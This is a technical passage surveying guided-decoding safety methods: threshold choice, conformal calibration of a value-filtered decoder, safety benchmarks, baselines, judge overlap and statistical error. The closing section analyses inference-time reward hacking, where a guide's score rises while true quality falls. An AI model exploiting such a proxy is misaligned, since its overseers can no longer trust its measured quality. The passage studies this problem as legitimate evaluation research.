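Most published methods set a gate's threshold by trying a few values and keeping the one that scores best, and some recompute it as the response grows. The most principled methods derive the threshold from an error rate that the developer is willing to accept.

### Fixed defaults and sweeps

Four of the methods described so far use a fixed number:

| Method | What the threshold applies to | Value | Basis for the choice |
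|---|---|---|---|
| Nudging | Strong model's top probability | 0.4 for Llama-2, 0.3 for Gemma-2 and OLMo | Best benchmark results |
| Weak-to-Strong Decoding | Geometric mean of six token probabilities | 0.8 | Default, with a sweep of four values |
| BlendIn | Strong model's top probability | 0.4 | Taken over from Nudging |
| Sparse steering (Hu and colleagues) | Strong model's entropy | About 1.0 | Peak of sweeps on the benchmarks |

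The sweeps used the same benchmarks as the papers' main results. A developer who picks the best setting on the test prompts will overstate how well it works on new ones, and the error is larger when performance depends sharply on the threshold. The error should be small for Nudging, because Fei and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 on three benchmarks and found strong results anywhere between 0.2 and 0.5.

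Song and colleagues tested thresholds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for Weak-to-Strong Decoding. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 kept improving as the threshold rose, so the default is 0.8, the highest value they tested, and the best value may be higher. They argue against going much higher because an extremely strict threshold would leave the whole answer to the small model. Arithmetic scores barely changed over the same range, so tuning on arithmetic alone would have given little reason to prefer 0.8.

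Hu and colleagues found that the best entropy threshold stayed near 1.0 across model families, model sizes and types of request, but the best intervention rate was less stable. This is a reason to fix the threshold and let the rate vary.

At BlendIn's default threshold of 0.4, Gan and colleagues measured intervention rates from 10% (a Llama guide and a Gemma base model on arithmetic) to 35% (a Qwen guide and the same base model on XSTest). They also tested other thresholds on arithmetic with a Qwen guide and a Llama base model. Accuracy was 25% at 0.3, 12% at 0.4 and 32% at 0.5, which would make the default the worst of the three. But elsewhere they report 29% for the same setting at 0.4, and with that figure accuracy would rise steadily with the threshold, so the test can't show which value is best.

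For new pairs of models, Gan and colleagues recommend tuning on 100 prompts if the intervention rate exceeds 20% and the results are poor. The developer tries three blend weights, then three thresholds, which takes about half an hour. However, 100 prompts are too few to distinguish similar settings. If six settings all had a true accuracy of 30% and their sampling errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy would be about 36%. Using the same prompts for every setting reduces this error but doesn't remove it, so the developer should measure the chosen setting again on new prompts.

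A fixed cut-off can also apply to a reward. In reward-guided speculative decoding, which Baohao Liao and colleagues introduced in 2025, a weak model drafts part of the answer and the system keeps the draft if its reward passes the cut-off. Otherwise the strong model takes over. Unlike ordinary speculative decoding, this method can keep a good draft that the strong model would rarely have written.

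The cut-off mainly trades quality against compute. Suppose drafting takes a tenth as much compute as writing with the strong model. If 70% of drafts pass and the strong model rewrites the rest, the average compute is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 of what the strong model would use alone, before scoring. If a stricter cut-off passes only 40%, the average rises to 0.7.

### Thresholds that move

CARDS, or cascade reward sampling, is a 2025 method by Bolian Li and colleagues that raises its threshold as the response gets longer. It accepts or rejects segments of text, which it divides at points where the strong model is uncertain. Einbinder and colleagues implemented a version for single tokens, with the threshold

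τ(t) = τ₀ + (t/T) × (r* − τ₀)

Here t is the position in the response, T is the maximum length, and r* is the target reward. The starting threshold τ₀ is 0.3 times the value of the prompt plus 0.7 times r*. A token whose value V is above the threshold τ(t) always passes, and one below it passes with probability exp[(V − τ(t))/0.1].

For a prompt with a value of 0.6 and a target of 0.9, the threshold starts at 0.81 and rises to 0.9. A token with a value of 0.8 would pass 90% of the time at the start, 58% halfway through and 37% at the end. Basing the starting threshold on the prompt's value makes the rule more lenient on difficult prompts. But the rise depends on the maximum length T, so the threshold reaches only 0.83 for an answer that ends a fifth of the way to T. A rising threshold is also better suited to scores that rise as an answer nears completion, as a reward model's scores on fragments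 may, than to a true value function, which stays level on average when the strong model writes alone.

CARDS gave uneven results when Song and colleagues used it as a baseline. On HH-RLHF, it raised Gemma-2-27B's total win rate from 47% without guidance to 81%, but left Llama-3-70B's unchanged at 60%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference between the two models comes from the threshold.

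TUSA instead sets the threshold at a multiplier times the average score of the last K tokens, where a token's score combines the guide's confidence with the rarity of the word. If that average is 0.02 and the multiplier is 1.2, a token needs a score of 0.024 before the guide may intervene. Zhu and colleagues introduced the moving average because the guide's uncertainty differs between contexts, so a fixed threshold could let the guide intervene almost everywhere in one text and almost nowhere in another.

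Raising the multiplier reduced the share of guided tokens from over 80% to under 20%. In one test, TUSA beat dense guidance by 8.0 points at a multiplier of 0.4, 11.0 at 0.6, 6.5 at 0.8, 10.0 at 1.0 and 1.2, and 4.5 at 1.4. The method therefore works over a wide range of multipliers, but the variation between them looks like sampling noise, so we can't tell from this test which is best.

Because the threshold is a multiple of a moving average, it detects changes in risk but doesn't set a fixed limit on how much risk the system will accept. If every token in a passage has the same score and the multiplier is above 1, none exceeds the threshold, however high the score is. A passage that is dangerous throughout can then look normal. With a multiplier below 1, the gate would stay open even if all the scores were equally low.

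### Filtering tokens by value

Value-filtered decoding, the method of Einbinder and colleagues, gives the threshold a direct meaning. The reward is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, so the value V is the probability that the response will be safe if π_S finishes it. Instead of multiplying each token's probability by exp(λV), the filter removes every token with a value below c:

π_c(a | s) = π_S(a | s) / Z_c(s) if V(s + a) ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

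Z_c(s) is the total probability under π_S of the tokens that pass. Of all the distributions that exclude tokens below c, π_S renormalized over the passing tokens has the smallest KL divergence from π_S, equal to log(1/Z_c(s)).

For example, suppose a response begins with token A 75% of the time and token B 25% of the time. The response is safe in 95% of cases after A and 35% after B, or 80% overall. A filter with c = 0.5 excludes B, which gives a KL divergence of 0.29. With c = 0.3, both tokens pass and their probabilities don't change. Reweighting with λ = 4 would reduce B's probability to 3% without a cut-off.

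The two rules also treat acceptable tokens differently. If two tokens have values of 0.99 and 0.90, the filter with c = 0.5 doesn't change their relative probabilities. Reweighting with λ = 4 raises the first token's probability relative to the second's by 43%, although both tokens are probably fine.

Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering with exact values never lowers the probability of a safe response and keeps it at c or higher. Their assumptions imply a stronger result, that with exact values any c above zero would make every response safe, and c would only determine how early the filter intervened. The value of a finished response is its reward, so the filter would reject any token that completed an unsafe response. Once the first token has passed, another acceptable token always exists, because the values of the possible next prefixes average to the current value, which is at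 least c. The unsafe responses that remain in practice must come from errors in the learned values or from limits on the search.

The program implements the filter by rejection sampling:

1. The strong model draws one token from its usual distribution.
2. The value model scores the prefix with this token added. If the score is at least c, the program keeps the token and moves to the next position.
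3. Otherwise, the program draws up to K − 1 more tokens and keeps the first one that passes.
4. If all K tokens fail, the program keeps the one with the highest score.

Any token that passes is an exact sample from the filtered policy. If all K draws fail, the last step is a fallback that can let through a token below the threshold. The experiments use K = 40, so all the draws fail 1.5% of the time if acceptable tokens have a total probability of 10%, but 67% of the time if they have only 1%.

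The value model is a three-layer probe on the strong model's hidden states. The filter avoids most of the computation that probes require in top-k reweighting because it starts with a single token, which the strong model has to process anyway if the program keeps it.

### The bound on false interventions

A false intervention occurs here when the filter rejects a token in a response that π_S would have completed safely. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the share of safe responses affected is at most

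c/(1 − c) × E[ (1 − p(x))/p(x) | the response is safe ]

where p(x) is the probability that π_S answers prompt x safely.

The proof tracks the odds that a response will be unsafe. Let V_t be the value after t tokens, and define

S_t = [(1 − V_t)/V_t] / [(1 − p(x))/p(x)]

This is the factor by which the odds of an unsafe response have changed since the prompt. By Bayes' rule, it is also the probability of the text so far among unsafe responses divided by its probability among safe ones. It starts at 1, and among safe responses its expected next value always equals its current value. This makes it a martingale, like a player's money in a fair game.

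In the example above, S is 0.21 after A and 7.43 after B. Of the safe responses, 89.1% begin with A and 10.9% with B. The average of S is therefore 0.891 × 0.21 + 0.109 × 7.43, which is 1 apart from rounding.

By Ville's inequality, if a martingale, such as a player's money in a fair game, is never negative and starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches k is at most 1/k. The value falls below c exactly when S exceeds [(1 − c)/c] × [p(x)/(1 − p(x))], and the inverse of this number is the bound for one prompt. With c = 0.5, the bound in the example is 25%, while the actual rate is 10.9%. The bound covers every position in the response at once, so it doesn't grow with the response's length.

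The average over prompts simplifies. Let p be the average safe rate across all prompts. Prompts that usually get safe answers contribute more of the safe responses, so each prompt has a weight of p(x)/p among them. This weight cancels the p(x) in the denominator:

E[ (1 − p(x))/p(x) | safe ] = E[ (p(x)/p) × (1 − p(x))/p(x) ] = (1 − p)/p

The bound is therefore c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p, and a developer needs only the strong model's average safe rate to calculate it. For p = 0.86, it gives:

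| Threshold c | Largest possible share of safe responses affected |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% |
| 0.3 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.7 | 38% |
| 0.86 | 100% |

Once c reaches p, the bound is 100% and gives no protection. The average also hides large differences between prompts. With c = 0.5, the bound is 1% for a prompt that gets safe answers 99% of the time, but 67% for one that gets them 60% of the time. Users who ask about sensitive subjects could have most of their acceptable answers changed, while most other users notice nothing.

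### Calibrating a learned value

The proof requires the current value to equal the average of the values that can follow it, but a trained network's estimates may not meet this condition. Small random errors are enough to break the bound. If the estimate for each token has an independent 0.1% chance of dropping below c by mistake, a safe 200-token response has an 18% chance of triggering the filter.

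The probe's scores aren't accurate probabilities either. Einbinder and colleagues trained it with a loss that gives extra weight to unsafe responses, because these are rare. On the test data, its scores differed from the observed safe rates by 13 to 20 percentage points on average, so a threshold of 0.5 doesn't mean a 50% chance that a response is safe.

They restore control with conformal calibration, a statistical technique that sets a cut-off from the ranking of held-out examples. It works as follows:

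1. The strong model answers a set of new prompts without the filter, and a judge model identifies the safe responses.
2. The value model scores every prefix of each safe response, and the program records the lowest score in each.
3. The program sorts the lowest scores. For n safe responses and a target rate ε, it multiplies n + 1 by ε and rounds down to get k. It sets c to the kth-smallest score.

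With 99 safe responses and a target of 5%, k is 5, so c is the fifth-smallest of the responses' individual lowest scores. If the next safe response comes from the same source, its lowest score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It is below c only if it takes one of the five lowest places, so the false-intervention rate is 5%.

This argument uses only rankings, so it holds for any value model, however inaccurate. Adding 0.2 to every score would raise c by 0.2 and change nothing else. At the same false-intervention rate, a poor value model improves safety less, because it gives many safe responses low scores and so requires a lenient threshold.

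The guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets. With 99 safe responses and a 5% target, the true rate is typically within about two percentage points of the target. Einbinder and colleagues used 1,000 held-out prompts, which produced about 860 safe responses on HH-RLHF, enough to reduce this variation to less than one point. A 5% target requires at least 19 safe responses.

Calibration also takes little compute because it never runs the filter. Until the filter first rejects a token, the response is what the strong model would have written anyway. Stored responses from the strong model therefore show whether a given threshold would have triggered an intervention, and one pass over them covers every threshold.

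### Results on three safety datasets

The experiments used Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and a small Gemma 4 model on prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. The measured false-intervention rate closely followed the target on all three datasets. The table shows how the target affected the responses on two of them, in percent:

| Target rate | HH-RLHF, unchanged | HH-RLHF, safe | HH-RLHF, helpful | BeaverTails, unchanged | BeaverTails, safe | BeaverTails, helpful |
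|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 84 | – | 100 | 86 | – |
| 5% | 83 | 83 | 50 | 85 | 86.5 | 57 |
| 25% | 64 | 89.5 | 47.5 | 69 | 85.5 | 55.5 |
| 45% | 44 | 93.5 | 45 | 48 | 90 | 56 |
| 65% | 31 | 96 | 43 | 31 | 92.5 | 51 |
| 85% | 13 | 96 | 42 | 15 | 95 | 47 |

At a target of 5%, the filter made no measurable difference to safety. The standard errors are about 2.5 points for safety and 3.5 for helpfulness, so the safety gain is reasonably clear from a target of 25% on HH-RLHF but only from about 65% on BeaverTails. In this test, a developer who wanted a large improvement in safety had to let the filter change roughly half of the responses that were already safe. The fall in helpfulness is partly intended, since the judge counts compliance with a harmful request as helpful.

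At the 5% target, the filter changed many of the responses that would have been unsafe. On HH-RLHF, it changed about 17% of all responses. With a false-intervention rate of 5%, only about 4 of those 17 percentage points come from safe responses. The other 13 must come from the 16% of responses that would have been unsafe, so the filter changed roughly four fifths of them. The same calculation gives about 75% for BeaverTails and 60% for PKU-SafeRLHF. But the overall share of safe responses hardly changed on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, so most of the unsafe responses that the filter changed must have remained unsafe. With a lenient threshold, the program can replace a rejected token with one that only just passes, and the answer may continue much as before.

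Einbinder and colleagues compared the filter with reweighting, ARGS and CARDS, using the same value model for all four. The filter stayed much closer to the original responses at a given level of safety. It balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as the other methods or better on HH-RLHF and BeaverTails, but had no advantage in this balance on PKU-SafeRLHF. On responses that would otherwise have been unsafe, it performed about as well as the others.

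The filter's advantage in similarity comes partly from the sampling procedure. The filter keeps the strong model's first draw whenever that draw passes, so many responses are identical to the originals. The other methods changed every response. But two ordinary samples from the strong model would usually differ too, so a change in wording doesn't necessarily mean a method has changed the model's behavior.

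On HH-RLHF, generation with the filter slowed from 69 tokens per second at the 5% target to 45 at the 85% target. The fallback occurred in fewer than 10% of responses in every setting except the 85% target on HH-RLHF, where it occurred in 68%. Einbinder and colleagues advise against such a high target because it does little to preserve the original responses.

### The noise test

A hard threshold should be robust to small errors in the value, since an error matters only if it moves a token across c. Einbinder and colleagues compare worst cases using total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any set of tokens. If no estimate is off by more than 0.1, the reweighted distribution can change by at most 0.20 at λ = 4 and 0.46 at λ = 10. The filtered distribution doesn't change if every token's value is more than 0.1 from c. But if most of the probability is on tokens with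 values close to c, the filtered distribution can change more than the reweighted one.

To test this, they added random noise to the value at every token. The columns give the size of the noise relative to the normal variation of the value within a response, and the entries are percentages of safe responses:

| Dataset and method | None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, filter | 93.5 | 93.5 | 93.0 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
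| HH-RLHF, reweighting | 90.5 | 91.5 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, filter | 93.5 | 92.0 | 91.0 | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, reweighting | 79.5 | 83.0 | 82.5 | 82.5 | 79.5 |
| BeaverTails, filter | 92.5 | 90.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 89.5 |
| BeaverTails, reweighting | 88.5 | 88.5 | 90.5 | 90.0 | 87.0 |

The filter scored higher than reweighting in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Einbinder and colleagues present this as evidence of robustness, but the filter was already ahead without noise, and robustness depends on how much each method's score drops when noise is added. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter lost 6 points under the strongest noise and reweighting lost none. The filter's large lead there also came from the 85% target, which Einbinder and colleagues advise against.

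Reweighting used λ = 0.2, at which even the largest possible difference in value changes the relative probability of two tokens by only 22%. Noise could hardly affect reweighting at this setting, so the test provides little evidence about whether strong reweighting amplifies errors. The results also cover only safety. Noise can cause false interventions by pushing the lowest score in a long response below c, and the safety score could stay high even if there were many more of them.

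### What the calibration doesn't control

The target limits changes to safe responses but not missed harms. The probe missed 24% of unsafe responses on PKU-SafeRLHF, 31% on HH-RLHF and 41% on BeaverTails, using a cut-off of 0.5 on its average score over the last quarter of a response. Controlling missed harms would be harder because the model writes new text after an intervention. A developer would have to generate and judge responses again for each threshold, and a stricter threshold might not always produce safer text.

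Every change also counts equally toward the guarantee, whether it replaces one word or ruins the answer. In one published example, a user asks about Molotov cocktails, and the original model declines and suggests safe alternatives. The filtered model gives a warning, then starts to describe what Molotov cocktails contain. Under the filter's 25% target, this counts as one permitted false intervention, even though it turned a safe answer into an unsafe one.

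A response counts as "safe" if the judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labeled it safe. The same model labeled the probe's training data. Its labels matched the researchers' own on 91% of 280 examples, so some of the responses in the calibration set were probably unsafe.

The calibration holds only while new prompts and responses resemble those in the calibration set. Suppose 90% of the safe responses in that set answer ordinary questions and have a false-intervention rate of 2%, while the other 10% answer sensitive questions and have a rate of 32%. The average rate is 5%. If sensitive questions later make up half of the safe responses, the average rises to 17% without any change to the filter. Longer answers can also raise the rate because they give the score more chances to fall below c. A new version of the strong model requires a new calibration and probably a new probe, since the probe reads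 that model's hidden states.

### Setting a weight from a constraint

A developer can also set the strength of reweighting with a target. Einbinder and colleagues describe a version that requires the average value of the next prefix to be at least c. The program uses the smallest λ that meets this requirement, which is zero if π_S already meets it. In the example with tokens A and B, the average value is 0.8. Raising it to 0.9 requires raising A's probability from 0.75 to 0.92, which takes λ = 2.2.

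LARA, a 2026 method, also uses a constraint to set a weight, here between reward and safety. A developer can then state a required level of safety instead of searching for a weight that produces it. LARA addresses a different error from conformal calibration, which limits unnecessary changes. In the version that Einbinder and colleagues describe, meeting the requirement also depends on the value model's accuracy. If the model overestimates safety by 0.1, a target of 0.9 produces an actual level of only 0.8, and no step like the conformal ranking corrects the difference.

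### Routing without labels

Conformal calibration needs a judge to label responses as safe or unsafe. A routing method from October 2026 avoids labels by using disagreement between models to decide which model should handle a case. With this kind of signal, a developer can set a threshold using only unlabeled prompts. For example, to send 20% of cases to another model, the developer measures disagreement on a sample of prompts and sets the threshold so that 20% of them exceed it.

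This controls the intervention rate but not the false-intervention rate. Disagreement doesn't show which model is right, and two models that make the same mistake will agree. Without labels or some assumption about how the models' errors are related, a developer can't tell whether the 20% contains most of the harmful responses or mostly harmless differences in wording.

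## What tests on preference and safety datasets measure

Researchers judge whether an intervention helped by grading the resulting text. Studies of guided decoding mostly take their prompts from a few public datasets and use another model to grade the responses.

### What the datasets contain

| Dataset | Contents | What a good result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Conversations in which people compared two replies for helpfulness or harmlessness | Safer or more useful answers |
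| PKU-SafeRLHF | Pairs of answers with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness | Safer answers that stay useful |
| BeaverTails | Questions and answers with labels for types of harm, such as hate speech and violence | Fewer harmful answers |
| HEx-PHI | 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories based on Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies | Fewer harmful answers |
| HarmfulQA | Harmful questions on ten topics, written with a language model | Fewer harmful answers |
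| XSTest | 250 harmless requests that look harmful, and 200 harmful ones for contrast | Few needless refusals |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions, including questions, writing, mathematics and code | Better instruction following |
| JustEval | 800 problem-solving tasks and 200 safety tests | Better answers overall |

The first three datasets contain human labels, but decoding studies often use only their prompts. Einbinder and colleagues had the strong model write 24 new responses to each of 5,000 HH-RLHF prompts, and a Llama model labeled the responses safe or unsafe. A result "on HH-RLHF" in such a study doesn't measure agreement with the people who labeled the dataset.

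How much a guide can improve safety depends on the strong model. The instruction-tuned model in the tests already answered safely 84% of the time on HH-RLHF, 76% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 86% on BeaverTails, so no guide could add more than 14 to 24 points. An untuned base model has much more room to improve.

Testing a model only on harmful requests can't detect needless refusals, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. XSTest therefore includes safe requests that sound harmful, such as how to kill a Python process. Refusal rates for its safe and harmful requests should be reported separately. A perfect model would refuse only the harmful requests, which make up 44% of the full set, so an overall refusal rate of 40% could be nearly ideal or very poor, depending on which requests were refused.

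Instruction-following scores for untuned models partly measure fluency. Hu and colleagues found that small Llama 3 base models repeated 17% to 19% of their three-word sequences on AlpacaEval, and about a third of the words in their answers came from the prompt. Qwen3 base models repeated only 4% to 7% of their three-word sequences. A guide that merely stopped Llama from repeating itself would raise Llama's score considerably.

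### What the scores mean

AlpacaEval 2's main score, the length-controlled win rate, corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. The benchmark fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice from the identity of the language model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length. It then calculates how often the language model would have won if the answers had been equally long. The judge's other preferences, such as a liking for lists, still affect the score.

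Many studies use AlpacaEval's instructions but not this score. Hu and colleagues grade the answers with a reward model, and Zhu and colleagues compare pairs of answers using two other scoring models. Their results can't be compared directly with the win rates reported for weak-to-strong search.

Judge-scored harmlessness is the share of answers that a judge labels safe, so it depends on the judge's instructions. Einbinder and colleagues instructed their judge to label an answer unsafe if it contained a slur, even as an example of what not to say. Descriptions of criminals' tactics also counted as unsafe if they gave actionable detail, even when the purpose was prevention, so advice on recognizing a scam could be labeled unsafe.

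A reward score is an average on an arbitrary scale, and a few answers can change it a lot. If one answer out of 100 goes from −30 to 10, the average rises by 0.4. In sparse steering, the reported difference between guiding every token and guiding only selected tokens was sometimes less than 0.4.

Similarity measures how closely the guided answer matches the meaning of the original, unguided one. A small network converts each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Identical answers score 1. Adding "not" to an answer may barely change its vector, so high similarity doesn't guarantee that the advice is the same. Similarity is desirable only when the original answer was acceptable, which is why Einbinder and colleagues also plot it separately for safe and unsafe originals.

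A net win rate compares two systems directly:

net win rate = (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + ties)

Zhu and colleagues compared TUSA with dense MARA on 700 BeaverTails prompts, using Llama-3.1-8B. TUSA won on both helpfulness and harmlessness 197 times, lost on both 159 times and tied 344 times. The net win rate is (197 − 159)/700, or 5.4%. This is the difference between wins and losses, not the share of answers that improved, so 38 wins, no losses and 662 ties would give the same figure.

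### The baselines a fair test needs

Four comparisons show whether weak-to-strong decoding is worth using:

- **The weak model alone.** If it does as well as the combination, the strong model adds only cost.
- **The strong model alone.** This shows how much the guide changed. It should use a reasonable prompt, because better instructions take almost no extra compute.
- **A tuned strong model.** This shows how much of the benefit of training the guide can replace.
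- **Best-of-N with equal compute.** Any method that spends more computation should beat the simplest way of spending it.

The main studies include different parts of this list:

| Study | Guide | Strong models | Prompts per test | Weak alone | Strong alone | Tuned strong | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Einbinder and colleagues | Probe on hidden states | 7B, 8B and a small Gemma 4 | 500 per plotted point | Can't write | Yes | No | No |
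| Hu and colleagues | Value models, 0.6B to 4B | 0.6B to 14B | 330 to 817; 100 in some tests | Can't write | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhu and colleagues | Network of 4 million weights | 3B to 8B | 167 to 700 | Can't write | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weak-to-strong search | Pairs of 7B models | 7B to 70B, and GPT-3.5 | 805 on AlpacaEval 2 | Yes | Yes | On summaries and reviews | Yes |
| Nudging | Aligned models, 7 to 14 times smaller | Up to 70B | 11 benchmarks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

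Value models and probes can't write answers, so steering with them needs a different first comparison. A developer could use the same probe to screen finished answers and replace any that fail with a fixed refusal. Einbinder and colleagues mention this alternative and note that it doesn't determine what the model should write instead. They don't test it, so it is unclear how much of the safety comes from steering and how much from having a good detector.

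The TUSA tests provide little evidence about whether TUSA can replace ordinary preference tuning, because the tuning may have barely changed the models used for comparison. Those models were tuned with a method called ConfPO at a listed learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸, more than ten times smaller than is usual for this kind of tuning. The results are consistent with this, as TUSA's net win rate on the three safety sets averaged 11.5% against the original models and 9.8% against the tuned ones.

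Zhu and colleagues used validation data to choose TUSA's threshold multiplier and temperature separately for each model and dataset, while MARA kept one set of trained weights and had no gate to adjust. Part of TUSA's lead over MARA could come from this tuning. A service that receives all kinds of requests couldn't choose settings by dataset.

### Counting the guide's own compute

A fair count includes every token that any model processes, weighted by the model's size. With m and n again standing for the compute per token of the strong model and the guide, top-k reweighting takes m + kn, and best-of-N takes N(m + n) if a scorer of the guide's size reads each finished answer once. The two are equal when

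N = (m + kn) / (m + n)

With k = 10, N is 5.5 when the guide is as large as the strong model and 1.8 when it is a tenth of that size. To justify its compute, the larger guide therefore has to beat best-of-5 or best-of-6, while the smaller one only has to beat best-of-2.

Hu and colleagues compared guided decoding with best-of-4 and best-of-8 because guiding every token with a value model as large as the language model takes roughly ten times the compute of ordinary decoding. Sparse guidance usually matched best-of-8 with about a quarter of the compute, but two choices may have weakened best-of-N. It drew each token from the 40 most likely, while guided decoding used the ten most likely. The finished answers were also ranked with the value model, although the reward model used to train it could have ranked them with one call per answer.

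A method's savings in compute, time and memory can differ. Hu and colleagues combined best-of-N with sparse guidance and compared it with plain best-of-N at equal quality on an H200 chip. For Qwen3-4B, adding guidance cut the time from 85.4 to 9.1 seconds but raised memory use from 8.6 to 19.7 gigabytes, because the chip had to hold both models. They processed one prompt at a time. Generating many candidates in parallel could narrow the difference in time without changing the difference in compute.

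### When the guide and the judge share a source

Value-filtered decoding used the same Llama model to label the probe's training data, judge the results, and serve as one of the three strong models. In some tests, the model therefore graded its own output.

Suppose this judge wrongly rates dangerous instructions as safe when they come with a warning. The probe learns to give such answers high values, and the filter steers the strong model toward them. If 10% of answers go from dangerous without a warning to dangerous with one, the safety score rises by 10 points even though the answers are no safer.

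Random errors instead make a gain look smaller. If a judge mislabels 9% of safe answers and 9% of unsafe ones, a true gain of 10 points is measured as 8.2. The Llama judge disagreed with the researchers on about 9% of a balanced sample, but its errors on filtered answers can't follow this pattern. A judge that called 9% of safe answers unsafe would hardly ever label more than 91% of answers safe, and the Llama judge labeled 96% of the filtered answers safe. Either the filtered answers were easier to judge, or most of the errors were harmful answers that the judge labeled safe.

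The overlap affects comparisons between steering methods less, because Einbinder and colleagues used the same probe and judge for all of them. It can still favor the method that follows the probe most closely. A separate reward model scored overall quality, but the safety results rely on the Llama judge.

Sparse steering has a milder overlap between training and evaluation. Hu and colleagues trained their value models with one reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and evaluated the answers with another. The two reward models are built on different networks, Qwen and Llama, and the researchers describe the evaluator as independent. But models from one series are likely to share preferences about style and content. The value models for Llama also started from smaller models in the same series.

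They therefore had GPT-4o grade 100 answers per benchmark from 1 to 10:

| Strong model and requests | No guide | Every token | Entropy gate | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 | 5.61 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 | 8.84 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 9.04 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
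| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 7.37 |

Guidance greatly improved responses to harmful requests by GPT-4o's scores as well, but the size of the benefit depends on the judge. When the value model guided every token of Qwen3-4B on ordinary instructions, the scores from the Skywork evaluator rose enough to close 95% of the gap to the tuned model, while those from GPT-4o barely improved. For Llama on harmful requests, guidance closed 90% of the gap by Skywork's scores and 53% by GPT-4o's.

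Shared preferences could explain some of these differences, but not all. On harmful requests to Qwen3-4B, Skywork rated the tuned model above the guided one, while GPT-4o did the opposite. GPT-4o also gave one combined grade for harmlessness, helpfulness and detail, so its scores don't show which of these improved.

The scoring models that judged TUSA come from Beaver-7B, a project by much the same research group that made BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF. Zhu and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on 100 responses. Beaver-7B agreed with the human labels 81% of the time on helpfulness and 87% on harmlessness, while GPT-4o agreed 79% and 91% of the time. With only 100 responses, these differences are too small to rank the judges. In a second check, on Mistral-7B v0.1, TUSA's net gain in helpfulness over MARA fell from 36.2% to 25.8% when GPT-4 was the judge, a drop of more than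 a quarter.

### Comparing gaps with standard errors

A standard error estimates how much a score would vary across new samples of prompts. For a share p measured on n prompts, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). A gap smaller than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance.

The noise test of value-filtered decoding shows why this matters. These are the shares of safe answers before any noise was added, with standard errors:

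| Dataset | Filter | Reweighting | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 93.5 ± 1.7 | 90.5 ± 2.1 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| BeaverTails | 92.5 ± 1.9 | 88.5 ± 2.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 93.5 ± 1.7 | 79.5 ± 2.9 | 14.0 | 3.4 |

The last column is calculated as if the two samples were independent. If both methods answered the same prompts, a paired comparison would probably be more precise. Only the gap on PKU-SafeRLHF, measured at the 85% target, is clear. The standard errors imply about 200 prompts per score. For a 3-point gap to equal two standard errors, each method would need about 650 prompts.

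The 5.4% net win rate in the TUSA comparison on BeaverTails has a standard error of 2.7 points. By the same calculation, four of TUSA's 15 results against MARA are more than two standard errors above zero. Zhu and colleagues mark 14 of the 15 as statistically significant, but they calculated significance from the variation between three runs on the same prompts, which doesn't show whether other prompts would give similar results.

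The reported variation between runs is also tiny. For Mistral-7B v0.1 on PKU-SafeRLHF, it is 0.1 points around a net win rate of 15.6%. With 199 prompts, changing one comparison from a tie to a win would move the rate by 0.5 points, so the three runs must have been nearly identical. The standard error across prompts is 4.7 points. This gain is still convincing, and 14 of the 15 results are positive, which suggests a real advantage overall, but most of the individual gains are too uncertain to interpret.

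### When the guide's score rises and quality falls

Over-optimization, or reward hacking, occurs when the guide's score keeps rising while true quality falls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the item's value.

A simple example shows how it happens in best-of-N. Rank all possible answers by the guide's score and give each a percentile from 0 to 1. Suppose true quality equals the percentile up to 0.9, but the top 10% of answers are worthless and have a quality of 0. The selected answer's average percentile is N/(N + 1), and its average quality is N/(N + 1) × 0.9^(N+1):

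| Answers drawn (N) | Guide's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.34 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.16 |

Quality peaks at N = 3. A study that reported only the guide's score would recommend the largest N available.

Khalaf and colleagues call the peak the hacking threshold. They prove that for best-of-N and some related methods, average true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, there is only one peak, so a developer can look for a single best setting.

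Their main experiment resembles weak-to-strong guidance, with 44-million-parameter reward models choosing among answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter model. A stronger reward model stood in for true quality and labeled the small models' training data, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. The test covered 800 prompts with 12,600 answers each. In some runs, true quality rose and then fell as the small model chose among more answers. In others, the small model's rankings were wrong from the start, and it was best to ignore them.

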